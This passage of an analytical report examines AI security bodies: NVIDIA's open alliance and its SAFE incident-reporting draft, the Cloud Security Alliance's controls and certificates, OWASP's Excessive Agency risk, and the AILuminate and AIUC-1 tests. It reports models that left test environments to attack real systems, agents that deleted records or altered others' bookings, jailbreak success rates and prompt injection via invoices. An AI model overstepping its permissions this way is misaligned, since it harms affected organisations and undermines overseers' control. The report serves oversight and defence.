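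One incident can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The controls that the alliance promotes mainly protect organisations that choose to install them, because an attacker who runs a model on private hardware can leave out the permissions and logs. Gene Moody of the security company Action1 told Infosecurity Magazine that safety controls on an isolated model are "just another layer of software" that a skilled user can remove. NVIDIA replies that closed weights don't stop determined attackers either. That is fair, but a closed provider can suspend an abusive account, which is impossible once a user has downloaded the model.

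The attack also began with a developer's test of its own models. Better isolation at OpenAI or models less inclined to leave the test environment might have prevented it. So the incident supports giving defenders access to open models, but it does not weaken the case for imposing duties on developers.

### Members' tools and the products they support

NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes what members had contributed by 4 August. The table sorts a sample of these contributions by the product or platform each supports.

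| Member | Contribution | Product or platform it supports |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | OpenShell, which limits what an agent can see and do | NVIDIA's own software for agents |
| Cisco | DefenseClaw, which governs running agents | NVIDIA's OpenShell |
| Okta | Sample code for agents' identity and access | Okta's Cross App Access protocol, inside OpenShell |
| CrowdStrike | Work on a specialised version of NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano model | CrowdStrike's Falcon LogScale |
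| Palo Alto Networks | Agent Guard and Agent Watch | Idira, its identity product |
| LangChain | Features that let interrupted agents recover | LangChain's frameworks for building agents |
| Amazon | Cedar, a language for writing permission rules | None named, though Amazon's cloud customers could use it |
| Microsoft | PyRIT and Assert, which test AI systems | None named |
| Uber | A system that reconstructs what agents did | Uber's own operations |
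| Capital One and Visa | Tools that find flaws in code | None named |

The security vendors' tools closely match the products they sell. Palo Alto took its two tools directly from one of its products, and CrowdStrike's model lets customers search the company's log software in plain language. NVIDIA benefits because Cisco, Okta and CrowdStrike built on its software or models. Companies that adopt those tools may find it convenient to run more of NVIDIA's software underneath.

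But most of the alliance's tools are open, which contradicts one prediction of the argument from interest, that free alternatives would be missing. A bank could use Cedar or OpenShell without hiring a vendor. Uber, which has no obvious security business to promote, already monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day with the system it shared. Shared tools save such companies engineering work, which is a fairly harmless commercial gain.

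Some contributions also predate the alliance. Cisco listed Project CodeGuard, which it had already given to CoSAI. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) calls the company's membership an extension of existing work and points to the public code of its AI Gateway, through which customers reach AI features. GitLab also wants customers to be free to choose between proprietary and open models, which suits a company that sells the layer between customers and models. Membership has brought these companies' existing projects more publicity and possibly new users.

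A few contributions deal with how models behave. NVIDIA's Garak scanner checks models for data leaks and jailbreaks before release. Microsoft's Assert turns a written description of expected behaviour into a test. Cognition, which makes coding agents, released an evaluation of alignment and security risks in models derived from open-source ones, and found that further training could reduce those risks. Developers can use this remedy, but nobody in the alliance has to, and a model that fails Garak's checks can still go on sale.

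Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told IT Brew he worries that attackers sometimes slip malicious code into open-source projects, where volunteers do much of the checking. He expects more contributors to sign their code, but signatures have the same limit here as in CoSAI's scheme for models.

### What SAFE would make members report

The alliance's most detailed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme for reporting incidents. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members drafted it, and the Linux Foundation published it for comment on 4 August (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026). Joining would be voluntary, but participants would accept fixed duties.

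Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three kinds of incident that members would report:

- An AI system accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it lacks permission.

Members would also report certain near misses. The company would have to tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for warning customers about a credible exposure of their data.

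Under the draft, unwanted behaviour is reportable even without a human attacker. It says that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that an event must still be reported if the agent believed its target was simulated. This clause is plainly a response to the summer's incidents, in which models attacked real systems during tests. CoSAI's charter, by contrast, left readers to infer whether such behaviour was in scope.

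But the behaviour has to cross a security boundary. The accounting firm's agent probably wouldn't trigger a report, because it deleted the firm's own records from a drive it had permission to use. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking probably would, because it changed another customer's reservation on the gym's system. A model's giving a paying user instructions for a weapon, or lying about its work, would fit none of the three categories.

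Developers, deployers, cloud companies, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could all take part in SAFE, so its duties wouldn't fall on deployers alone. A closed developer has records of what its model did and could report an incident itself, but an open-weight developer usually can't see what happens on a customer's servers and would need the customer to supply the evidence. SAFE would therefore probably produce more reports from closed developers than from open-weight developers like Mistral, even though it would apply equally to open and proprietary systems.

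TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) counts nine categories of evidence that members would have to preserve, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals. The article warns that an event that leaves none of these traces could go unnoticed, because the list also influences what investigators recognise as an incident.

Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that a harness resembles an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators could use to find "the right set of controls for the industry". NVIDIA publishes harness software, so this approach would suit it commercially. It would also help investigators, since a record of a tool call is much easier to check than a theory about why a model made it.

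### Could a finding change a model?

SAFE couldn't require a developer to change a model. Its investigators would review models, safeguards, tools, monitoring and staff decisions, so they could conclude that a model's training had contributed to an incident. A developer might then mention retraining in its 90-day update. But the Linux Foundation says the scheme focuses on learning, not on blame or enforcement, and the draft contains no power to delay a release.

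The possible recommendations that THE Journal lists for an agent that enters a real system are all controls: blocked network access by default, lists of approved targets, independent checks of isolation, live monitoring, and an automatic stop when the limits of the agent's permission are unclear. These would have helped in July, and developers would have to install most of them in their own test environments. But an automatic stop, like CoSAI's sandbox check, would end only one run.

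Comments on the draft go to a public GitHub repository. Neither the foundation nor the alliance appears to have released a summary of the comments or a revised draft, and the alliance's website still lists SAFE as its current request for comments. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios in August that there had been "very little pushback".

Critics outside the alliance have focused on incentives. NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation compare SAFE with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets American pilots report mistakes confidentially. NASA runs that system and has no power to punish anyone, and pilots who report promptly receive limited immunity for inadvertent violations. SAFE offers no such protection, and TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* points out that regulators and injured parties would keep their legal rights. A company could therefore preserve detailed records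 for SAFE and later have to give them to an opponent in court.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that no public body would fill NASA's role. Governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". He wants individual reports to stay confidential and their lessons to become public by default, with narrow and reviewable exceptions, so that a company can't suppress a lesson merely because it is embarrassing. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that air traffic controllers can see a plane go off course without any report, whereas the public learns about an AI incident only when the company discloses it. Accascina answered that SAFE would at least create a common system of record.

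The lack of legal immunity counts slightly against the view that companies drafted SAFE to protect themselves, since immunity would have been the obvious thing to request. But they may have recognised that a private alliance can't grant it. Immunity could also make developers less accountable for incidents they had the means to prevent.

### Why the largest developers stayed out

According to Tech.eu, which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI and Google both signed the July letter, and both have released open-weight models, as has Meta. Simple opposition to open weights therefore can't explain why OpenAI and Google stayed out. When Tech.eu asked Weatherford why OpenAI wasn't a member, he said that a number of big companies hadn't signed up and mentioned the foundation's vetting queue, but he didn't say that OpenAI was in it.

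The three companies may have had several reasons not to join. The alliance's founding statement criticises defences that "sit inside a few opaque systems", which a seller of closed models might not want to endorse. It also uses an attack by OpenAI's models as its main example. Joining would have invited questions about SAFE's reporting duties just as OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing incidents of the kind it covers. All three already had CoSAI for joint security work and may have preferred a forum they helped to found.

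Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a separate organisation to turn their safety promises into testable standards, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali account of reporting by The Information. If they form it, their absence from NVIDIA's alliance could reflect a wish to write their own standards for frontier models, including standards for behaviour.

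OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are absent from the alliance, so they can't have steered it towards controls from inside, yet its members still chose mostly controls. This weakens one version of the argument from interest. Open-weight developers, chip makers and security vendors had their own commercial reasons to prefer controls, and the summer's attacks gave them a good security reason too. CoSAI's preference for controls may also be less due to the frontier developers than critics suppose.

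The absence also limits what SAFE can achieve. The two companies whose models caused the summer's best-known incidents wouldn't have to report to it, so Cybersecurity Dive questions how widely companies will adopt it. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the vendor Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that the major developers "need to be at the table". He also wanted agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its authority, a question SAFE leaves to existing law.

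## Control catalogues and certificates from the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) and OWASP were publishing security guidance before CoSAI or NVIDIA's alliance existed. CSA is a non-profit that sets standards and issues certificates for cloud computing. OWASP, a community of volunteers, is best known for its ranked lists of software risks. Both have extended their work to AI and have seats on CoSAI's steering committee. But neither needs the approval of CoSAI's sponsors to publish its own guidance, so their documents help show what security specialists write when those sponsors don't have the final vote.

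### From a cloud catalogue to an AI catalogue

The Cloud Security Alliance launched its AI Safety Initiative in December 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023). All five became founding sponsors of CoSAI seven months later. CSA planned from the start to certify organisations and give credentials to professionals. *Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Safety Effort* (Mackie, 2023) reported that more than 1,500 experts were taking part in four working groups, including one on controls and another on governance and compliance. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also took part. The timing test is hard to apply here because companies and officials were both involved at the launch.

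The catalogue CSA published is mostly about security, despite the word "safety" in the initiative's name. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 controls in 18 domains, up from 243 controls in the first release, in 2025. Seventeen of the domains come from CSA's older catalogue for cloud computing, although CSA added AI controls to several of them. The only new domain, Model Security, has 13 controls for threats such as poisoned models, prompt injection and the theft of weights.

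The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) divides the work among five roles: the model provider, the application provider, the cloud provider, the AI customer, and an "orchestrated service provider" that supplies the layer between models and applications. Under CSA's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, an AI customer is responsible for controls against security, privacy and compliance risks within its own organisation. An accounting firm that bought a finished invoice agent would be an AI customer. The matrix also shows who typically owns each control, which can be the model provider, the customer or several parties together, according to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*.

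The Cloud Security Alliance gives model providers their own guidance on every domain, so a frontier developer can't dismiss the matrix as a document for customers. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) asks for more than a published model card. It calls for an assessment at least once a year by independent people outside the teams that build and run the system. However, much of the text is the same for every kind of provider. The advice on the yearly assessment includes nothing specific to companies that train models.

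### How much concerns model behaviour

The control titles roughly indicate how much of the matrix concerns behaviour. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists all 243 controls from the earlier edition. The table sorts them using a broad definition of behaviour that includes explainability (how well people can understand a model's decisions).

| Subject, judged by title | Controls | Examples |
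|---|---|---|
| The model's own behaviour | 7 | Bias and fairness assessment, model hardening, model failure |
| Checks and limits around a running model or agent | 8 | Output validation, guardrails, agent access restriction |
| Encryption and keys | 21 | Key rotation, key recovery |
| Physical security of data centres | 15 | Surveillance, cabling, secure utilities |
| Everything else | 192 | Backups, staff screening, supplier agreements |

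The first two rows together make up about 6 per cent of the matrix, as many controls as CSA devotes to the physical security of data centres. This count weights every control equally, though hardening a model against attack could easily cost a developer more than all 21 encryption controls. It still shows that CSA could have written much of the catalogue before there was demand for AI controls. Data loss prevention, anti-malware software and firewalls each have their own control, and vendors were selling all three long before they sold prompt filters. The controls therefore match vendors' products closely, but in these cases mature security practice explains the match well.

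CSA's matrix includes some subjects that CoSAI's founders ruled out. It has controls on bias and fairness and on ethics committees, whereas CoSAI's charter explicitly excludes bias. The five companies that helped launch CSA's initiative also sponsored CoSAI. Their involvement evidently didn't keep bias out of every security catalogue, although CSA's partners may have had less say over its matrix than CoSAI's founders had over their charter.

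Several parts of the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance for model providers affect training or release. The Alliance advises providers not to train models on data that contains passwords, and not to let the same person train, validate and deploy a model without independent oversight. A new deployment can trigger an extra assessment. Customers may also have a say in who gets the access rights needed to deploy or modify a model already in production.

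These rules could delay a release. If the engineer who trained a model is the only person available to validate it, the company has to find somebody else. But the rules concern who does the work, what data they use and when someone checks it, so a model could satisfy all of them and still delete files without permission in one run out of ten.

CSA comes closer to a behavioural commitment in its advice on audits. It tells model providers to focus their risk assessments on training data, bias, robustness and ethical compliance. When an audit finds a problem, they should weigh the safety of the model's outputs and the potential for misuse, deal with critical issues first, and test again to confirm the repair worked. A developer could turn this into a rule that no model ships until it passes the second test. The advice requires a repair schedule with clear deadlines but doesn't require the developer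 to keep the model off the market in the meantime.

CSA's comparison of its matrix with the European Union's AI Act mainly shows which of the matrix's controls the Act lacks. Bregkou reports a "full gap" for 85 of the 247 controls, which means that the Act has no counterpart to them. Many concern matters such as data centres and encryption, which the Act doesn't prescribe. For the American government's AI risk frameworks, the figure is 110. These numbers support CSA's claim that its matrix adds practical security measures to the law. A developer can't use them to find out which behavioural duties in law are missing from the matrix, though a reader who saw only the word "gap" could easily think so.

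### What a certificate costs

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) runs a certification scheme called STAR for AI. CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels. At Level 1, a company completes a questionnaire about the controls, and CSA lists it in a public registry. The company can also have CSA's software, Valid-AI-ted, score its answers. Level 2 requires an outside assessment.

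The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) opened Level 2 that November and named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first companies to qualify, but the requirements have since changed. At first, applicants needed a completed questionnaire, a Valid-AI-ted score and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that the European Commission had found unsuitable for the AI Act. *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, describes this as an initial version meant to meet an immediate need while the industry learned more. Companies can now qualify through ISO/IEC 27001, a general information security standard, without the AI management certificate. This opens the scheme to more companies, but customers can't tell from a Level 2 badge alone whether anyone has certified how the supplier manages AI.

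The Cloud Security Alliance's *Submit to the STAR Registry* lists prices for STAR certificates in general, with no separate price for AI. The fee depends on the number of employees within the certificate's scope.

| Service | Smallest organisations | Organisations with 11 to 25 employees | Largest organisations | Corporate members of CSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid-AI-ted score | $595 | $595 | $595 | Free |
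| Certificate | €600 | €1,200 | €12,000 | 20% discount |
| Attestation | $650 | $1,300 | $13,300 | 20% discount |

A company pays the certificate or attestation fee to CSA on top of what its auditor charges. CSA says these fees fund the STAR programme. The fees are small for a frontier developer, and even the largest member would save only €2,400 on a certificate. Consultants earn money too. One seller on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers to help companies fill in and submit the questionnaire.

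The $595 buys up to ten scoring attempts within a year, with AI-written feedback after each one. The software scores a company's account of its controls and doesn't test the model. A supplier can keep revising its answers until it passes, and in doing so it may fix real weaknesses or may just get better at writing answers.

CSA has its own financial interest in how strict the scheme is. It earns a fee when a company gets a certificate, so it would lose income if it adopted a behavioural limit that many models failed. It would have this incentive even if no developer lobbied it. But a certificate that everyone could get would soon be worthless to buyers, and CSA would lose income that way too. By Lerner and Tirole's reasoning about lenient certifiers, a company as well known as Microsoft could have settled for a self-assessment, yet it was among the first to go through the stricter process.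 Perhaps it had regulated customers who wanted an audit, or a founding partner wanted to help launch the scheme.

The scheme may also supply the step that was missing between a published risk and a vendor's sale. CSA writes both the list of controls and the questionnaire, which now has 320 questions, so the link between its guidance and a purchasing form is explicit. It also encourages purchasing departments to use STAR listings when they choose AI suppliers. If a bank accepts only listed suppliers, a software company without guardrails for its model has a reason to buy or write some before it answers the questionnaire.

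Companies gain in other ways from helping CSA. Precize advertises in *Cloud Security Alliance’s brand-new AI Controls Matrix (AICM v1.0)* that it was a named contributor. According to Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*, CSA's new AI foundation acquired an open specification for managing the actions of running agents, thanks to the generosity of Vanta, a corporate member. Vanta sells software that helps companies prepare for audits, so it stands to benefit if more customers ask for certificates. A donated specification can still be good, and Vanta's competitors can also use this one because it is open.

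### Excessive Agency

OWASP's GenAI Security Project publishes a list of the ten leading risks for applications built on large language models. One of them, Excessive Agency, is close to what happened to the accounting firm. *Rogue AI*, part of a series by the security vendor Trend Micro, quotes OWASP's definition, in which models "undertake actions leading to unintended consequences". The stated causes are excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and the remedies are to limit access and capabilities appropriately and to involve a person in decisions.

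| Stated cause | The accounting firm's case | Remedy | Without buying a security product | Product on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The agent's file tool could delete as well as move | Remove the delete command | Change the tool's code | Gateways that block particular requests |
| Permissions | The agent's account had rights over client records | Narrow those rights | Use the drive's settings | Access-control products such as Palo Alto's Idira |
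| Autonomy | Nobody approved the deletion | Have a person confirm destructive commands | Add a confirmation step | Platforms for running agents |

The firm could have applied all three remedies without a security vendor if it had somebody who could edit the agent's code. A company with thousands of agents would find it much harder to manage each agent's rights by hand, so a vendor's product would be worth buying. OWASP's advice therefore creates a market for these products, though it doesn't require anyone to buy them.

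All three causes are in the application built around the model. OWASP doesn't list another possible cause, that the model is too ready to delete things when a drive is full. A firm that worked through OWASP's causes would never get to asking the model's developer to reduce that tendency. The list therefore leaves the work to whoever builds or runs the agent, even though model developers don't control OWASP by vote.

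Trend Micro criticizes OWASP's list for having no entry for misalignment, by which the company means an AI system that somebody has compromised or that behaves in an unintended way. It also criticizes the list for not separating intended from unintended causes. The company wants security teams to know whether an attacker subverted a system, someone built it to do harm, or it went wrong by accident.

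Whether an attacker was involved matters fairly little for preventing damage, since tight permissions help in either case. It matters more after an incident. If an attacker hid instructions in an invoice, the firm should search for other doctored invoices and change its passwords. If there was no attacker, it should check its other agents that use the same model and tell the developer. A list that treats both cases alike can help a firm lock down an agent, but it is little help in finding out who needs to fix what.

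Trend Micro acknowledges that OWASP covers intent in a separate governance checklist. For many organisations, that checklist says, the most pressing threat without an adversary is "shadow AI", the use of AI tools their employer hasn't approved. So OWASP's volunteers do consider harm without attackers, and they may have left the distinction between such harm and attacks out of the top ten to keep a short list simple.

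Trend Micro is a premier sponsor of CoSAI and has a commercial interest in a broader idea of "rogue AI", which gives it more threats to sell protection against. But it also calls for evaluations and alignment checks both before and after a system is deployed, and runtime filters can't do the checks before deployment. Its call for more attention to model behaviour fits the earlier point that security vendors have little to lose from it. Trend Micro doesn't propose that developers withhold models that fail the checks.

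OWASP's project accepts sponsorship and publishes a catalogue of security products where readers worried about a risk can find a seller, so sponsors have a commercial reason to care which risks are on its list. But some entries in the edition that Trend Micro discussed would do little to sell those products. Overreliance, meaning that people trust a model's answers too readily, is largely a matter of training staff, and the expense of preventing model theft falls mostly on the developer. Comparing successive editions would be a better test of the sponsors' influence. Critics would have a stronger case if a risk moved up the list soon after sponsors began selling a remedy, without new research or incidents to justify the change.

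### A complaint from a competitor

In July 2026, within days of the Open Secure AI Alliance launching, CSA criticised it for having no charter and recommended its own matrix. Security bodies compete for the attention of the same customers, and CSA earns certificate fees from companies that adopt its catalogue, but its criticism is still worth considering on its merits.

CSA was right about the charter. The alliance was asking governments to change their approach to open models, and outsiders couldn't see who had approved that request or how members could object to it. CoSAI published a charter in the month it launched. The alliance still doesn't appear to have one, even allowing a few weeks for a new organisation to write its rules.

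Recommending the matrix is less convincing as a response to the alliance, because CSA lists what a company should have in place, while the alliance's members mostly offer software for doing it. A bank could use CSA's matrix to decide that its agents need restricted access, then restrict it with one of the alliance's free tools. The matrix also can't replace SAFE, the alliance's plan for companies to share incident reports, because a company can satisfy its own controls without telling competitors what went wrong. CSA is more useful to a customer who wants an outside check, since the alliance has no certificate.

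The Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP seem to be competing for security teams, which mostly choose controls for systems they run. Neither criticises the other for failing to limit what developers may release, which would be an obvious weakness to point out if they were competing to offer the most complete account of AI safety.

### Volunteers, sponsors and professional habit

OWASP's volunteers, CSA's working groups and CoSAI's sponsor-governed workstreams all recommend restricted permissions, human approval and logs or monitoring in some form. This may be because people who have spent their careers securing software recommend the remedies they know. Corporate votes can't fully explain the agreement, because the three organisations make decisions differently.

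Trend Micro's survey of other catalogues supports this. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, catalogues attackers' methods against AI systems in ATLAS, which covers prompt injection and poisoned models but doesn't address rogue AI directly. Researchers at MIT assembled a much broader collection of more than 700 AI risks from the existing literature, sorted by who caused them, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the harm arose before or after deployment. Their collection, which wasn't written as a checklist for security teams, includes misaligned behaviour that people introduce while designing and developing a model. OWASP's account of Excessive Agency omits this cause.

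The security lists aren't independent, however, because the Cloud Security Alliance tells model providers to draw on OWASP's top ten when they write their audit policies. Some of the similarity may therefore come from borrowing, which would make three matching lists weaker evidence of a shared habit than they appear. OWASP's volunteers also have employers, so a vendor that can't buy a vote there can still pay an engineer to spend a day a week on a draft, as sponsors do at CoSAI.

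Professional habit explains the choice of remedies better than it explains the limits of CoSAI's charter. Security specialists at CSA included bias and fairness in a catalogue full of controls for things like encryption keys and door locks. CoSAI's founders shared many of the same concerns and included five of the same companies, but they chose to leave bias out.

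## Tests and certificates for model behaviour from MLCommons and AIUC-1

People from eight of CoSAI's 14 founding sponsors, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have worked on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests several things CoSAI's charter excludes. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that began as a project to measure the speed of AI systems. A startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), goes further and sells certificates and insurance for agents' behaviour. Both projects have attracted much business support, which suggests that companies can make money from more than security.

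### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe the first full version, which covers 12 hazards:

- Physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Non-physical: non-violent crimes (including hacking), hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.
- Dependent on context: sexual content and specialised advice.

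CoSAI excludes hateful content and malware, which overlaps with hacking. AILuminate doesn't cover bias or check whether answers are accurate. For medical, legal, financial or election advice, a chatbot passes if it adds a suitable disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong.

MLCommons hired three outside suppliers to write 24,000 English prompts. Half are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for the official test. Each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users. Some ask for harmful material outright, and others try a simple trick such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert who adapts an attack to a particular model. The chatbot answers each prompt once, with no follow-up.

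A group of language models then judges whether each answer breaks the rules. MLCommons won't disclose which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise build the same group into its product and get a perfect score. MLCommons tuned the group to miss as few violations as possible, so the group also flags many harmless answers.

The score $S$ is the percentage of answers judged to be violations. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

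$$S = \frac{N_{\text{unsafe}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%, \qquad S^{*} = \frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and using the worse of their scores.

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | $S$ of 0.1 per cent or less |
| Very Good | $S^{*}$ of 0.5 or less |
| Good | $S^{*}$ between 0.5 and 1.5 |
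| Fair | $S^{*}$ from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | $S^{*}$ of 3 or more |

MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a report that grades OpenAI's GPT-4o mini "Good" overall, lists thresholds of 12.2, 36.6 and 73.2 per cent for indiscriminate weapons, which imply a reference score of 24.4 per cent. Suppose a model gives violating answers to 300 of the 1,000 weapons prompts. Then $S$ is 30 per cent, $S^{*}$ is 30 / 24.4, or about 1.23, and the model gets a Good for weapons. It would get a Very Good with 120 violations ($S^{*}$ of 0.49) and a Fair with 400 ($S^{*}$ of 1.64). It could have at most one violation to get an Excellent.

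Some of the 300 would be false alarms. The judges also raise false alarms on the reference system, so the ratio cancels out much of the error. But a grade of Good still means only that a model did about as well as the better small open models, not that 300 violations is acceptable.

### What the grades showed, and who saw them

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems tested in English under version 1.0. None was rated Excellent. Four were rated Very Good, including two Claude 3.5 models, and eight were rated Good, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two were rated Fair, and one, an older research model that MLCommons had included as a control, was rated Poor.

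Two models from the French developer Mistral scored Fair on their own and Good with an output filter. Mistral didn't have to retrain either model to get the better grade. Security vendors also sell filters to protect against prompt injection, so a benchmark of model behaviour can create demand for the same sort of product as a security standard.

Those models date from 2024. By 2026 MLCommons had tested 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. It has also extended the safety test to French. Its pages are inconsistent about whether a Chinese version is out or still in progress, and whether the current safety test is version 1.0 or 1.1.

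The newest part with results is a draft jailbreak test, version 0.5, which measures how far a model's share of acceptable answers falls when the prompts include attacks. MLCommons reports that none of 39 models did as well under attack as in the ordinary safety test. It withheld the models' names, as it does for benchmarks still in development, so buyers can't use the results to choose between suppliers. The test's attacks may also be too weak. In preliminary work described by Ghosh and colleagues, the testing company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to a model and raised their success rate from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps.

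MLCommons is still developing a test for agents, so the accounting firm couldn't have learned from AILuminate whether its invoice agent was likely to delete files.

Developers can stop MLCommons from publishing their grades. MLCommons names three qualifying systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that are missing from its French results because their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results. The omissions don't show that the grades were bad, but NVIDIA's is awkward because one of its employees is the first author of the benchmark's main paper.

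Developers seldom report comparable results themselves. AI News reported that most entries in the table of safety and responsible AI benchmarks in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index were blank. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks.

No developer appears to have said publicly that an AILuminate grade made it change or delay a model, though this may have happened. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes practice tests that developers can use while they adjust a model, with results they can keep private. The published grades covered systems that were already publicly available, so they came too late to affect the initial release of those systems.

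### Who pays for AILuminate and does the work

Sponsors fund AILuminate, and companies that sponsored version 1.0 could choose to have their systems included in the first results. Employees of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Intel and Qualcomm co-wrote the main paper with academics and non-profit staff. One of the three chairs works at Google and the other two at universities. The working group settled design questions, such as which hazards to include, by consensus.

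In response to concerns about conflicts of interest, MLCommons says that its directors owe their duty to the organisation, that several outside suppliers write the prompts, and that developers have little long-term incentive to cheat. The use of outside suppliers is the best of these safeguards. The claim about incentives is doubtful, since a better grade could help a company sell its model. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, MLCommons also has to send its secret prompts there. It warns that if those prompts are recorded, models could be trained on them.

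The contributors have been fairly open about the benchmark's weaknesses. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) grew out of their work and says that the team behind version 0.5 had identified problems that could give people a false sense of safety. This self-criticism is useful, but it isn't an independent review. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), an outside report, reaches a similar conclusion, that models do well on safety tests under normal conditions but their defences weaken under deliberate attack. But it relies on MLCommons' own results, so it can't confirm that the judges graded correctly.

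These arrangements support the division-of-labour explanation for CoSAI's narrow scope better than anything in CoSAI's charter does, because many of the same companies work on harmful content elsewhere. At MLCommons, however, they accepted only a grade, and a developer graded Poor has no obligation to act on it.

### AIUC-1 and the company that owns it

AIUC launched its standard for agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that one founder, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic and the other, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. AIUC has raised about €47 million.

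The auditing firm Schellman (2026) says AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE. More than 60 security leaders from large companies belong to the AIUC-1 consortium. Resilient Cyber, whose author has joined it, names Salesforce, JP Morgan, Oracle and Databricks among the members. Most of these companies buy or build agents, which fits the customer-demand explanation.

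AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas. The aims in the table come from arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software quality website. Most of the examples come from *AIUC-1 Pre-Certification*, which advertises a tool for preparing for the audit.

| Area | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Prevent unauthorised access | Resist prompt injection |
| Safety | Prevent unintended and harmful actions | Test the agent before deployment; have an outsider test for harmful or out-of-scope outputs |
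| Reliability | Make the agent behave predictably | Handle errors properly |
| Accountability | Keep the agent's actions traceable | Keep logs; check suppliers |
| Data and privacy | Protect the data the agent handles | Limit what the agent collects |
| Society | Respect wider norms and laws | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

The safety requirements are separate from the security ones, but the company that wants a certificate for its agent has to meet both. If that company built the agent on somebody else's model, the model's developer has no direct duty, though it might have to answer questions when the company checks its suppliers.

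A software company that sold the invoice agent would therefore have to test it for unwanted actions. If the agent deleted client records, the company could restrict what it can do and test it again. The company could also switch to a better-behaved model, which would put some pressure on the developer of the old one. In AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), Kvist says certification "requires the guardrail that would prevent real-world incidents". A guardrail is a control, so AIUC-1 tests behaviour but lets companies fix failures with the kind of safeguard that security bodies also recommend.

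### Testing, certifying and insuring

AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects evidence and writes detailed reports. The standards body BSI also sells the part of the audit that covers a company's policies and operations, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Certification involves thousands of staged attacks and failures based on real incidents, with further testing at least every quarter. Quarterly testing has an advantage over a yearly questionnaire because a developer can update an agent's underlying model at any time.

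The voice software company ElevenLabs announced its AIUC-1 certificate in February 2026, after more than 5,000 simulations. Insurers then offered a policy covering its customers' voice agents, for example if an agent gives a customer wrong information. ElevenLabs' chief executive called certification a step towards helping companies deploy agents at scale. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says a January revision had added controls specific to voice. Working with ElevenLabs may have shown AIUC what its standard lacked, or AIUC may have wanted to sell to voice companies. Both would be normal for a young business.

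Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced in May that its agents had qualified for the AIUC-1 certificate. Its platform also supports AIUC-1 audits, so it will gain if more companies seek the certificate. Mindgard, a security vendor, explains the standard and then invites readers to test agents with its own product.

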